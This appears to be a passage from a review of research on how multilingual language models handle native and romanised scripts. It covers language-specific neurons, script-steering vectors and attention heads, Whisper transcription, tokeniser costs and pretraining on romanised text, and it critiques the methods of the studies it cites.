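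Two choices in the measurement also matter. Karne counts a feature as shared even if it is barely active in one script and very strong in the other. Karne also compares features at the last token of each sentence. If the sentences ended in a full stop, as ordinary sentences do, that token was the same in both scripts. This can't explain the gap between related and unrelated pairs, because the unrelated sentences would have ended in a full stop too. But overlap could be much lower in the middle of a word, where the Cyrillic and Latin tokens differ.

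### Finding the units tied to a language

Verma and colleagues first identified units that are active mainly for one language, then tested whether the same units would still be picked out when that language is written in another script.

The method for picking them comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It begins by running text in several languages through the model and recording, for each neuron, the share of tokens in each language on which its value is above zero. Call this share $p_k$ for language $k$. Dividing by the total turns the shares into proportions, and the entropy of the proportions measures how evenly they spread over the $L$ languages:

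$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{p_1 + \dots + p_L}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} q_k \log q_k$$

For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 2% each of English and Russian tokens would have proportions of about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and an entropy of 0.28. If it were active on 60% of tokens in all three languages, its entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Low entropy means that the neuron is active mainly on one language, or a few.

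Selecting by entropy alone would include neurons that are rarely active. A neuron active for 6% of Hindi tokens and 0.2% of the others has the same entropy of 0.28. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron's activation share in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation shares, which was 51.5% of tokens in Llama-2 70B. From the neurons that passed, they took those with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 or 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Only 836 were for English, compared with between about 5,000 and 6,200 for each of the six other languages.

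*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which applied the same idea to sparse features, notes that a neuron shared by a few languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, probably, they thought, because the two languages share some characters. If so, some of their language neurons were responding to script, a possibility that Verma and colleagues set out to test.

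### Three written forms of Hindi, three sets of units

Verma and colleagues took sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Russian and Chinese, from a multilingual collection of translated sentences. They used software to romanise the non-Latin ones in two ways, with any diacritics ("darvāzā") and without ("darvaza"). They ran the whole selection three times, once with the original scripts and once with each type of romanisation, and compared the resulting sets of units, for both ordinary neurons and sparse features.

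In Llama-3.2-1B, the sets of units selected for the three forms of Hindi were nearly disjoint. Across the non-Latin languages, the overlap between native script and romanised text was typically below 0.3. Romanised Hindi's overlap with English was close to zero, even though the two share an alphabet. For sparse features, the overlap between native and romanised text stayed low in all layers. For neurons, it rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and then fell again.

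The two Latin versions of Hindi also shared few units, only slightly more than either shared with Devanagari. Both use Latin script, so script itself can't explain the difference between them. The units seem to depend on particular letters and tokens, and a bar over a vowel changes the tokens.

As a comparison, Verma and colleagues kept the native script and shuffled the words in each sentence. The overlap between the units selected for the original and shuffled text was about 0.60, and often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai or Korean. So the method selects mostly the same units when the tokens stay the same, even if the sentence no longer makes sense. The low figures for romanised text are therefore unlikely to come from an unstable method.

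Verma and colleagues repeated the main tests on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Overlap with English stayed near zero, and overlap between the scripts stayed low. In the Llama models, the overlap between scripts rose from about 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.25 at 8 billion. Verma and colleagues stress that 0.25 is still far below the 0.60 for shuffled text, and they take the separation to be a lasting trait of these models. But the overlap more than doubled, and Karne also found that overlap grew with model size. Neither study tested models larger than 27 billion parameters.

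A model that can't read romanised Hindi would naturally activate different units for it. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had the models translate from each written form into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which gives higher scores to translations closer in meaning to a reference.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native / romanised | Llama-3-8B, native / romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native / romanised |
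|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

The paper concludes that the larger models understand romanised text and still keep the scripts apart. This is convincing for Russian, because the models score similarly on both scripts and the overlap stays low. It is only partly true for Hindi, and the models clearly struggle with romanised Urdu and Japanese. Most of the detailed results come from the 1-billion-parameter model, which barely understands romanised Hindi, so its units may be separate partly because it never learned the romanised form properly.

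The Hindi scores also seem to conflict with Saji and colleagues' conclusion that models understand romanised input about as well as native script. Saji and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma-2 model, but they tested single common words in everyday spellings. Verma and colleagues tested whole sentences that software had converted by fixed rules, which can produce spellings that few people would use. Those spellings may account for some of the separation they found. They also looked at a collection with more natural romanisation, but only as a supplement, because its sentences don't match across languages.

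### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Karne counted every feature active on a sentence, and most of these probably concern the sentence's content. Verma and colleagues removed content features before comparing.

Their rules for sparse features required a feature to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of that language's tokens. No topic comes up in 98% of sentences, so a feature for elephants or court cases could never qualify, however well it worked in both scripts. A feature can qualify only if it responds to something found in almost every sentence of a language, such as its letters, its most common words and endings, or perhaps some of its grammar. The rule for ordinary neurons has a similar effect, because they must also be active on a large share of tokens.

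An example with invented numbers shows how one model could produce both findings. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 90 features in each script.

| Kind of feature | Latin version | Cyrillic version | Active in both | Language-associated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sentence is about | 65 | 65 | 65 | no |
| Serbian in either script | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Serbian in one script only | 20 | 20 | 0 | yes |

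If we count all the features, 70 of 110 are shared, an overlap of 0.64, which is close to Karne's result for the largest model. If we count only the language-associated features, 5 of 45 are shared, an overlap of 0.11, which is the figure Verma and colleagues report for their smallest model. Verma and colleagues accept something like this picture, writing that language-neutral components exist alongside the script-specific ones and that shared meaning doesn't require the representations to merge. But they also claim that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from comparing the 1% of neurons that best distinguish languages.

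Although the selection excludes content, Verma and colleagues' result is still evidence that most units which mark a language depend on how it is written. The selection would keep a neuron that was active on Hindi in any spelling and on nothing else, because that neuron would have very low entropy in all three runs. It would then appear in all three sets, so the overlap would have been high if the model had many neurons like it. Verma and colleagues also switched off groups of these units and found that this changes what a model writes, which a later section describes.

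The design can miss shared units that are slightly less selective. Each run keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so whether a neuron is selected depends on the other neurons' entropies in that run. In the native-script run, a neuron that detects Devanagari is active only for Hindi and Marathi, which gives it an entropy of 0.69. A neuron that was active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script and, because the languages are related, on 20% of Marathi, Bengali and Urdu tokens would have an entropy of 1.24. Detectors for Devanagari, Hangul, Cyrillic and the other scripts would be selected ahead of it. In the romanised runs, all the languages are in Latin letters, so those detectors are inactive and the same neuron might be selected. The comparison would then list it as a unit for romanised Hindi only, although it behaves identically in both scripts. Nobody has measured how often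 this happens. The shuffling test doesn't help, because shuffled text keeps its script and the same detectors would still be selected first.

Verma and colleagues tested how well the activity of each unit predicts known properties of a language, such as its family, syntax and sounds. The few units common to native and romanised text predicted these properties better than units found in only one. This hints that a small core of units may represent the language independently of its spelling. But the test takes the best scores among many units over a limited number of languages, and such scores can be high by chance.

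The studies differ in other ways that could account for part of the gap. Serbian has a one-to-one conversion between its scripts and plenty of text in both, while Hindi has no fixed Latin spelling and probably has very unequal amounts of training text in its two scripts. Karne analysed the state of the whole layer at the last token of a sentence, while Verma and colleagues analysed the neuron blocks at every token. The studies also used different generations of models. Nobody has run Karne's comparison on Hindi, or the entropy selection on Serbian.

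### Measuring both on the same sentences

Gurgurov and colleagues have come closest to answering this question. They compared the model's whole internal states on pairs of native and romanised sentences, and found that the states for the two scripts become less similar in later layers (see the next section). But they didn't separate content from language markers, so their result could come from either.

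A decisive experiment would need few new tools. It would use one model and the same sentences in Serbian Latin, Serbian Cyrillic, Devanagari Hindi, Hindi typed in Latin script, and English, with some unrelated sentences as a baseline. It would run the entropy selection once, treating each written form as a separate language. This would directly reveal any unit for Hindi in both scripts, because the unit would be active on both forms of Hindi and inactive on the rest. All the units would compete for the same places, so the competition would no longer change from one selection to another.

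The researchers could then compute the overlap separately for content units and language-associated units. If the reconciliation above is right, the content units should overlap strongly across scripts and almost as strongly between Hindi and its English translation, while the language-associated units should overlap weakly. If a model stores Hindi as two languages, the Devanagari and romanised versions of a text should share no more units with each other than either shares with the English translation. If it stores one language with two spellings, the two versions should share many units that the English translation lacks.

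Overlap would still not show which units the model uses. To find out, the researchers could repeat the patching experiment with one group of units at a time, with the model answering in Hindi instead of Italian. Copying only the content units from a romanised prompt into a Devanagari one should change the word in the answer but not its script. If the script also changed, the units would not separate fully into content and script.

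## What inside the model decides which script it writes?

Gurgurov and colleagues changed the script of a model's answers by adding a vector to its internal states or by replacing the output of a few attention heads. They used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 and Aya-Expanse models from their transliteration test, and derived both methods from Hindi and Arabic, each written in its native script and in Latin letters. Switching from Latin to native script was easier than the reverse. They attribute this to Latin being the model's default script, with dedicated components for other scripts.

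### Where the scripts separate

They first measured how far apart the two forms of a sentence are inside the models. For each sentence, they averaged the internal states over all its tokens at each layer, then compared the scripts using three measures. A linear probe is a simple classifier that labels text as native or romanised using a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Cosine similarity measures how closely two states point in the same direction. The Fisher ratio compares the distance between the two scripts' averages with the spread of sentences within each script, so it is high when the scripts form tight, separate clusters.

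In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to almost perfect in the later ones. Similarity fell with depth, and the Fisher ratio peaked in the upper third of the model.

The probe's low accuracy in the early layers is odd, because Devanagari and Latin text share almost no tokens and a good classifier should be able to separate them at the first layer. The early states may have been too small in scale for the probe as it was trained. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the high accuracy at most layers of Aya-Expanse-32B to overfitting, but accuracy would also be high if the script were readable from the start. It is safer to conclude that the scripts move further apart in the late layers than that script information first appears there.

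### Adding a script direction

With $\bar{h}_l$ standing for the average state in each script at layer $l$, the steering vector from the 900 sentence pairs is:

$$v_l = \frac{\bar{h}_l^{\,\mathrm{lat}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\mathrm{nat}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_l^{\,\mathrm{lat}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\mathrm{nat}} \rVert}$$

A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the Latin average is (3, 1) and the native average is (0, 5), the difference is (3, −4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives $v_l$ = (0.6, −0.8). To push towards Latin at a strength of 0.25, the program adds (0.15, −0.2) to the state. To push towards the native script, it subtracts the same amount.

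It does this at all 32 layers, and the additions accumulate because each layer passes on a running sum. If all the vectors pointed the same way, their sum by the last layer would have a length of 8.

The test prompts came from a separate collection, and the model wrote 60 tokens for each. At a strength of 0.25, switching rates were high in both directions. Latin-to-native switching was close to 100% at even lower strengths, while native-to-Latin switching was less reliable over the same range. One prompt, written in Devanagari, was a question about how to get better at managing time. With the vector added, the model answered in romanised Hindi, starting with "Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal ko sudharne ke liye" ("to improve your time management skills") and continuing with numbered tips.

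Gurgurov and colleagues counted an answer as a success if a language-identification program assigned it to the target script, so an English answer to a Hindi question would count as a switch to Latin script. They also had another model, Qwen3-8B, rate the answers for relevance and coherence, but an English answer could score well on both.

### Languages that did not contribute to the vector

They then tried a vector combining Hindi and Arabic on other languages. Pushing towards Latin mostly worked, turning answers in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai, Chinese characters and other scripts into Latin letters. When they pushed the other way, the resulting script varied by language. Polish answers drifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

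Some of this asymmetry follows from how the vector was built. One end is Latin script, and the other is an average of Devanagari and Arabic, which matches no real script. Subtracting the vector therefore moves the model's state away from Latin but not toward a particular script. Polish and Indonesian text did not shift to Devanagari or Arabic, so something else in the model must influence which non-Latin script it uses. Cyrillic is a natural choice for Polish because several related languages use it.

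For this test the researchers identified scripts by character codes alone, so they couldn't distinguish French written in Arabic letters from an answer in Arabic, or romanised Russian from English.

### Finding the heads that matter

Adding a vector at every layer doesn't show which components normally set the script. Attention heads are convenient to test because each one makes its own contribution to the internal state, which a researcher can replace while leaving the rest alone. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

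Gurgurov and colleagues ran the model on 50 pairs of prompts with the same content in both scripts. They saved every head's output at the last token of the native version, then ran the romanised version with one head's output replaced by the saved one. They did the same in reverse, and measured the change in what they call the script margin:

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{nat}}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{lat}}} e^{z_t}$$

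Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the two sets contain the tokens that begin with a native-script character and those that begin with a Latin one. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that the next token is in native script rather than Latin. If Latin tokens have ten times the total probability of Devanagari ones, the margin is −2.3. A head that raises it by 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, from 10 to 1 against Devanagari to about 4 to 3 against. An increase of 0.3 multiplies the odds by only 1.35.

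When native outputs replaced Latin ones, five heads stood out, one each in layers 20, 24 and 26 and two in layer 30. Their effects were on a scale of up to about 2. When Latin outputs replaced native ones, no head stood out, and the scale went up to only about 0.3. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that a few components produce non-Latin script, while Latin script comes from many small contributions. The depth of the five heads fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that the base version of the same model settles on a specific non-English target language at around layer 24.

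The ranking adds the sizes of each head's two effects. This favours heads that promote native script, because those effects are several times larger. A head with effects of 1.5 towards native script and 0.05 towards Latin scores 1.55, while one with effects of 0.1 and 0.3 scores only 0.4, despite its larger effect towards Latin. All the later tests use this ranking, which puts the switch to Latin at a disadvantage. Ranking the heads separately for each direction might narrow the gap, but probably wouldn't close it, because no single head had a large effect towards Latin.

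### What happens when the heads change

The next test used 70 new Hindi prompts, each in both scripts, and the model again wrote 60 tokens. The percentages are the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that changed script.

| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace five heads' output at the first token only | 36% | 4% |
| Replace five heads' output at every token | 100% | 77% |
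| Set ten heads' output to zero at every token | 0% | 20% |

Intervening on five random heads, or on the five lowest-ranked ones, did not change the script. The script also stayed the same when the intervention used only the top two or three heads, or almost any pair from the top five.

A simple threshold would produce a jump from 0% with three heads to 100% with five, so the jump does not show that each head is indispensable. The model always wrote the highest-scoring token, so the script changes only when native-script tokens outscore Latin ones. Suppose the native-script score minus the Latin score starts at −8 and each head adds 2. Three heads would raise the difference to −2, leaving the answer in Latin letters, while five would raise it to +2 and switch the answer to the native script.

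Changing one token was enough for about a third of the Latin prompts, but the rest needed the replacement throughout. So the model doesn't set the script once at the start of an answer. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that slip into another language partway through a response, similarly describes one internal process that maintains the intended language and another that carries the meaning.

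Gurgurov and colleagues varied the heads but always took the replacement values from the same prompt in the other script, so the values might carry information about particular words as well as the script. Qian and Scherrer dealt with this problem by also copying states from unrelated sentences.

The heads they found for Hindi and for Arabic overlapped heavily in all four models, whereas the language-associated units of Verma and colleagues mostly change with the script. Replacing the values of the Hindi and Arabic heads also switched the script of most answers in Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, though again less reliably towards Latin. The location of the heads therefore carries over between languages, but the signal they supply may differ between Russian and Japanese, because the replacement values for each language came from prompts in that language.

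Replacing heads can change the language of an answer as well as its script. Asked in Marathi for a short story, the model began one in Marathi, in Devanagari. With ten heads replaced, it told a different story in romanised Hindi. Given the romanised Marathi prompt, the model answered in romanised Hindi even without any intervention, and replacing the heads changed the answer to Marathi in Devanagari. Language and script changed together in this example, though the model may simply be poor at romanised Marathi. A Thai answer stayed in Thai script.

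Other researchers have found heads tied to particular languages. *Focusing on Language* (2025) found that switching off the top 2% of heads for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language than switching off random heads did. Nobody has yet checked whether the script heads are among that top 2%.

### The 80% that stayed in Devanagari

Gurgurov and colleagues' main evidence for Latin as a default comes from setting the top ten heads to zero. This turned 14 of the 70 Devanagari answers into Latin, and none of the Latin answers into Devanagari. They interpret the 14 switches as the model falling back on Latin when its native-script heads were set to zero. With 70 prompts, 14 switches are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 31%, so the difference from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

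Setting a head to zero is crude. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that a head's output consists of an average that is present on almost any input and a part that depends on the current input. Zeroing removes both, whereas replacing the output with its average removes only the second part. Some of the 14 switches could therefore result from general damage to the model. Zeroing random heads had no such effect, which makes this less likely, but random heads may also do less in the model overall.

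The other 56 answers stayed in Devanagari, and other components may have compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of a model adjust when a researcher removes a component, which partly preserves the behaviour and makes the component look less important than it was. These substitutes are hard to spot in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked at eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model ranked a backup head above an ordinary one about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the main heads had been removed, the figure was 94%. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested heads singly in an intact model, so their ranking could easily have missed such backups.

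But later layers can repair little here, because only one layer follows the two heads in layer 30. The ten heads may also never have been the only route, since other heads could read the script from the prompt or from what the model had written so far, both of which were in Devanagari. The results show only that the ten heads are enough to switch the script when they receive the right values. The model could write Devanagari without them four times out of five, although the paper's name for them, a "script-mediation gate", suggests that native-script output has to pass through them.

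The larger models sometimes gave weaker results, and Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that these models spread script control over more heads than the ten they tested. Ten heads are about 1% of those in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.2% of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so "compact" describes script control better in the smaller models. The evidence comes from two model families and two source languages that people often type in Latin letters, so a language with little romanised text online might behave differently.

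### The same direction in a speech model

Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, found script directions in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. One part of Whisper processes the audio, and another, the decoder, writes the transcript much as a language model would. The audio contains no letters, so the input gives no hint about which script to use.

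For Serbian, the researchers had Whisper transcribe each recording twice, after a short text prompt in Cyrillic and after the same prompt in Latin letters. They averaged the decoder's states for each script over ten recordings, took the difference at every layer, and added it while Whisper transcribed new speech. Accuracy is one minus the share of characters that need correcting, so 1 is a perfect transcript in the target script. These are the scores for Serbian in Cyrillic:

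| Whisper model | No intervention | Cyrillic prompt | Script vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| small | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| medium | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| large-v2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| large-v3 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The vector helped most in the smallest models, where prompting had little effect. In the medium model, prompting worked better than the vector. A vector from a single recording did almost as well as one from ten, scoring 0.50 in the tiny model and 0.94 in large-v2. The method also worked for Mandarin, raising large-v2's accuracy for traditional characters from 0.73 to 0.91, though prompting did equally well.

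A probe could tell the two Serbian scripts apart in every decoder layer of large-v2, including the first, and could do the same for traditional and simplified Chinese characters. This is another reason to doubt that the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B lack script information.

The Cyrillic-to-Latin vector from Serbian also worked on other languages. It raised the romanisation score of large-v2 from 0.01 to 0.69 for Hindi and 0.67 for Russian, and from 0.02 to 0.53 for Greek. Japanese reached only 0.28 and Korean 0.20. Shim and colleagues then used the imperfect transcripts this produced to build a new vector for each language, which raised Japanese to 0.62 and Korean to 0.51. The opposite direction, into Cyrillic, worked less well. Italian reached 0.43, while Hindi, Greek, Japanese and Korean reached between 0.05 and 0.19.

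So the asymmetry also appears in a different kind of model, and here the target is one particular script instead of an average of two. But the reference texts exaggerate the gap. Software produced them letter by letter, often from a romanised version, whereas Whisper's spelling tends to follow the pronunciation. For example, the Cyrillic reference for the Italian "specifico" is "специфицо", which wrongly has a "ts" sound in place of the final "k". Whisper's output, "специфико", has the correct "k" but was marked as an error. Some of the romanised references have similar faults.

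### Latin, English or the usual script?

Gurgurov and colleagues counted scripts, not languages, so the 14 answers that switched to Latin letters could be in romanised Hindi or in English. Romanised Hindi would support the idea that Latin is a default script, while English may show only that the model falls back on English.

Separate evidence suggests that English is also a default. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Qian and Scherrer found an English signal at layer 13, long before the layers with the script heads. In their more detailed tests on Gemma-3-4B, adding a single averaged direction switched most answers to English, but changing a handful of sparse features linked to the two languages had no effect. English, like Latin script, can therefore have one clear direction in the model's state without a few identifiable parts that produce it.

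Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and found that a few features in late layers largely control the output language. They also found that the dominant language had fewer features active on most of its tokens, and suggest that English acts as a default and needs less explicit marking. Tang and colleagues found far fewer neurons for English than for other languages, which fits this explanation. In these studies, any default to Latin script could just be a result of the default to English.

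When Shim and colleagues pushed Whisper's Japanese and Korean transcripts towards Latin letters, some names and loanwords came out in English spelling, including "victoria harbour", "Internet" and "communication", instead of a romanised form of what the speaker had said.

Whisper's behaviour without intervention is evidence against a general preference for Latin output. In large-v2, unprompted transcripts of Hindi, Greek, Japanese, Korean and Russian scored 0.02 or less against romanised text, because the model wrote them in their native scripts. Whisper does write Serbian mostly in Latin letters. In large-v3, an unprompted Serbian transcript scored 0.93 against the Latin text and 0.18 against the Cyrillic. When nothing in the input suggests a script, Whisper seems to choose the one it has seen most often for that language.

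## Why would a model favour the Latin script?

Researchers have suggested several possible causes of latent romanisation: training text dominated by English, the romanised text that people type online, vocabularies that split other scripts into small pieces, and names and loanwords shared by many languages. A preference for the most familiar script, as in Whisper, can't explain latent romanisation, because pieces of "darwaza" appear even when the prompt clearly calls for Devanagari.

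### English text and typed text

The models in which Saji and colleagues found latent romanisation were trained mostly on English, while models trained on a balanced mix of Japanese and English form intermediate answers in Japanese. English therefore probably plays a part. It explains why "door" appears in the middle layers, but not why "aza" does, because English text alone doesn't teach a model how a Hindi word sounds. The model must have learned elsewhere that ज़ा corresponds to "za", possibly from Hindi typed in Latin letters or from names that appear in both scripts, such as दिल्ली and "Delhi".

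People often type Hindi in Latin letters, but it is less clear how much of this text reaches training data. Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) suppose in *RomanSetu* that some does, but they didn't measure it. The survey by Jayakumar and colleagues cites *RomanSetu* for an "abundance of incidental romanized content", which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

There is some indirect evidence that Llama-2 7B had seen romanised text in Indian languages. Before any extra training, it translated five Indian languages into English about equally badly from native and Latin script, scoring 22.5 out of 100 for both on chrF, which measures matching strings of characters. In preliminary tests, Husain and colleagues also found that it translated Hindi better when the romanisation imitated everyday typing than when it followed a fixed scheme. The model may have seen Hindi typed this way during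 training, but the everyday spellings also take fewer tokens, which could have the same effect.

Later training can add a preference for English. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon v3.3, which Gnani.AI adapted to eight Indian languages. The last stage of training rewarded correct answers whether or not they were in the requested language. The share of Indian-language reading questions the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in untuned models. When the expected answer was in romanised Nepali, 54% to 92% of the outputs looked like English, though half of the instructions were in English.

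### How many tokens a Hindi word takes

If Llama-2's tokeniser splits दरवाज़ा into single characters, the word takes seven tokens, including one for the dot under ज. The romanised form, "darwaza", takes three if it is split into "dar", "wa" and "za". Husain and colleagues measured similar averages for Hindi with this tokeniser, at 7.36 tokens per word in Devanagari and 2.98 in Latin letters.

Saji and colleagues suggest that latent romanisation may help a model handle this kind of gap between English and a language that needs many tokens per word. But the gap depends heavily on the tokeniser. The table shows the token count for romanised text divided by the count for the same text in native script, so a figure below 1 means that the romanised text needs fewer tokens.

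| Tokeniser | Hindi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Evon v3.3 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

Most of these figures come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), which used 10,000 strings per language that native speakers had romanised by hand. The Llama-2 row uses averages from Husain and colleagues, and the Evon row uses averages from Raj and colleagues. Both teams used other texts and romanised them with software, so small differences between rows mean little. The Sarvam and Evon tokenisers, designed with Indian languages in mind, reverse the advantage of Latin letters.

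Latin script alone doesn't keep token counts low. Mizo, a language of India written in Latin script, needs about 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English with every tokeniser that Arimbur and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the small amount of Mizo text on the web.

If splitting words into many pieces causes latent romanisation, the effect should fade as vocabularies improve. The models studied so far test this only weakly. *MorphTok* (2025) counted how often tokenisers split off a Devanagari vowel sign as a separate token in 1,024 Hindi sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's tokeniser did so 12,330 times, about 12 times per sentence, and Gemma-2-2B's did so 2,157 times, about twice per sentence. Latent romanisation occurs in both model families, so it doesn't seem to require very heavy splitting.

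Mistral-Nemo would allow a better test, because romanising Hindi saves no tokens with its tokeniser, while romanising Sinhala cuts the token count to 17% of the original. If token counts matter, the model should show more latent romanisation in Sinhala than in Hindi. The model has probably seen much less Sinhala than Hindi, though, so a positive result would need a further check.

### Training on romanised text

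Jayakumar and colleagues trace the practical use of romanisation back to early translation systems, which transliterated names missing from their dictionaries. By 2023, researchers were using romanisation to adapt multilingual models to languages in unfamiliar scripts.

Husain and colleagues then tested romanisation on Llama-2 7B, which had little ability in languages other than English. They trained one copy further on text in native script and another on the same text romanised, using about 500 million words for each of five Indian languages and for English. They then trained both copies to follow instructions. When translating from English, the romanised copy scored 46.9 on chrF and the native-script copy 37.4, even though software had to convert the romanised answers back to native script. When translating into English, the romanised copy scored 50.8 and the native-script copy 49.8. The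 native-script copy was better at judging sentiment.

In the original model's final internal states, English sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with romanised Hindi and 0.40 with Devanagari Hindi. For Tamil, the two figures were nearly the same, so romanised text isn't always closer to English.

Romanised languages share an alphabet, pieces of words and some information about sound. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*. They trained 16 encoders, which are models that analyse text rather than write it, one for each combination of four sets of eight languages and four kinds of input: native script, romanised text, phonetic symbols and a cipher. The cipher shifted each romanised letter along the alphabet by a number of places that depended on the language. A shift of four, for example, turns "apple" into "ettpi". This keeps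 the Latin alphabet but removes any resemblance in spelling or sound between languages.

Models pretrained on one set, which consisted of related languages in several scripts, learned to find names in languages not included in the pretraining. Their average F1 score was 0.63 with native script, 0.68 with the cipher, 0.68 with phonetic symbols and 0.72 with romanised text. The cipher therefore produced more than half of romanisation's improvement over native script, without any shared words or sounds.

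Jung and colleagues attribute this to their tokenisers, which replaced characters from an unfamiliar script with an unknown-token placeholder and so discarded the text. Tokenisers with byte fallback, including those of the Llama models, don't have this problem, so much of the benefit of romanisation wouldn't apply to them. For languages included in pretraining, romanised text scored about the same as native script, at 0.85 and 0.84.

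The rest of the benefit seems to come from longer shared tokens. Across languages, scores were lower where more of the shared tokens had one or two characters (correlations of −0.56 and −0.54) and higher where more had at least three (up to 0.65). Many of the longer shared tokens come from names and loanwords. For example, "Kaenada", the romanised Korean for "Canada", shares "ada" with the English word. But many of the tokens found with the logit lens are single letters or pairs, such as "w" and "j", which carry little meaning across languages.

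### Does learning a native script teach a model the Latin one?

Latent romanisation concerns models that write, and Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, trained models of this kind from scratch. The models had 467 million, 709 million or 1.03 billion parameters. They learned from the same 21.7 billion words in native script, phonetic symbols or Latin letters, in English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on a particular task. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, of the largest models at recognising what a user is asking for:

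| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning and test text | Eight pretraining languages | Four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | Native script | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Phonetic symbols | Phonetic symbols | 84.5 | 67.5 |
| Romanised | Romanised | 84.9 | 70.4 |
| Native script | Romanised | 64.0 | 57.5 |

According to the abstract, the advantage of romanised pretraining widens with scale, but this depends on the task. Without fine-tuning, the lead on the four new languages grew from 5.9 points in the smallest model to 10.3 in the largest. On summarisation in the pretraining languages, the lead shrank from 5.9 points to 3.4.

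The romanised models also did better in English, by 2.4 points at the largest size, although romanisation leaves English text unchanged. With only one script to cover, the tokeniser has more room for longer English pieces, which may account for some of the gain.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to latent romanisation. The largest native-script model scored 84.7 on Hindi in Devanagari, but only 57.1 when fine-tuned and tested on romanised Hindi. If it converted Devanagari into Latin letters internally, one might expect it to handle romanised input better. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may process input differently from how it produces output. Each pair of languages also received an equal share of the training text, so English didn't dominate it as it did for Llama-2.

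Romanised fine-tuning did help GPT-2 Large, an older model trained on English, raising its average on the same task from 45.0 to 60.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that romanisation helps when a model doesn't know the native script and hurts when it does. Husain and colleagues' results don't entirely fit this, because romanised fine-tuning also worked better than native-script fine-tuning for BLOOM 7B, a multilingual model that had already learned several Indian languages in their own scripts.

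### Chinese and Japanese

Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds*, tested how much romanisation reduces performance in languages that have plenty of training text. They trained separate encoders of 149 million parameters for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese. For each language, they trained the models on the same documents in native script, in plain Latin letters and in Latin letters with diacritics. The table shows the change in average score across five tasks relative to native script, in percentage points.

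| Language | Plain Latin letters | With diacritics |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Russian | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Japanese | −3.2 | −1.3 |
| Chinese | −4.3 | −2.1 |

Vietnamese already uses Latin script, and its scores didn't drop notably even when the software removed the tone marks. The losses in Chinese and Japanese were larger when the model had to label individual characters or words than when it classified whole sentences, where context helps distinguish characters with the same romanised form.

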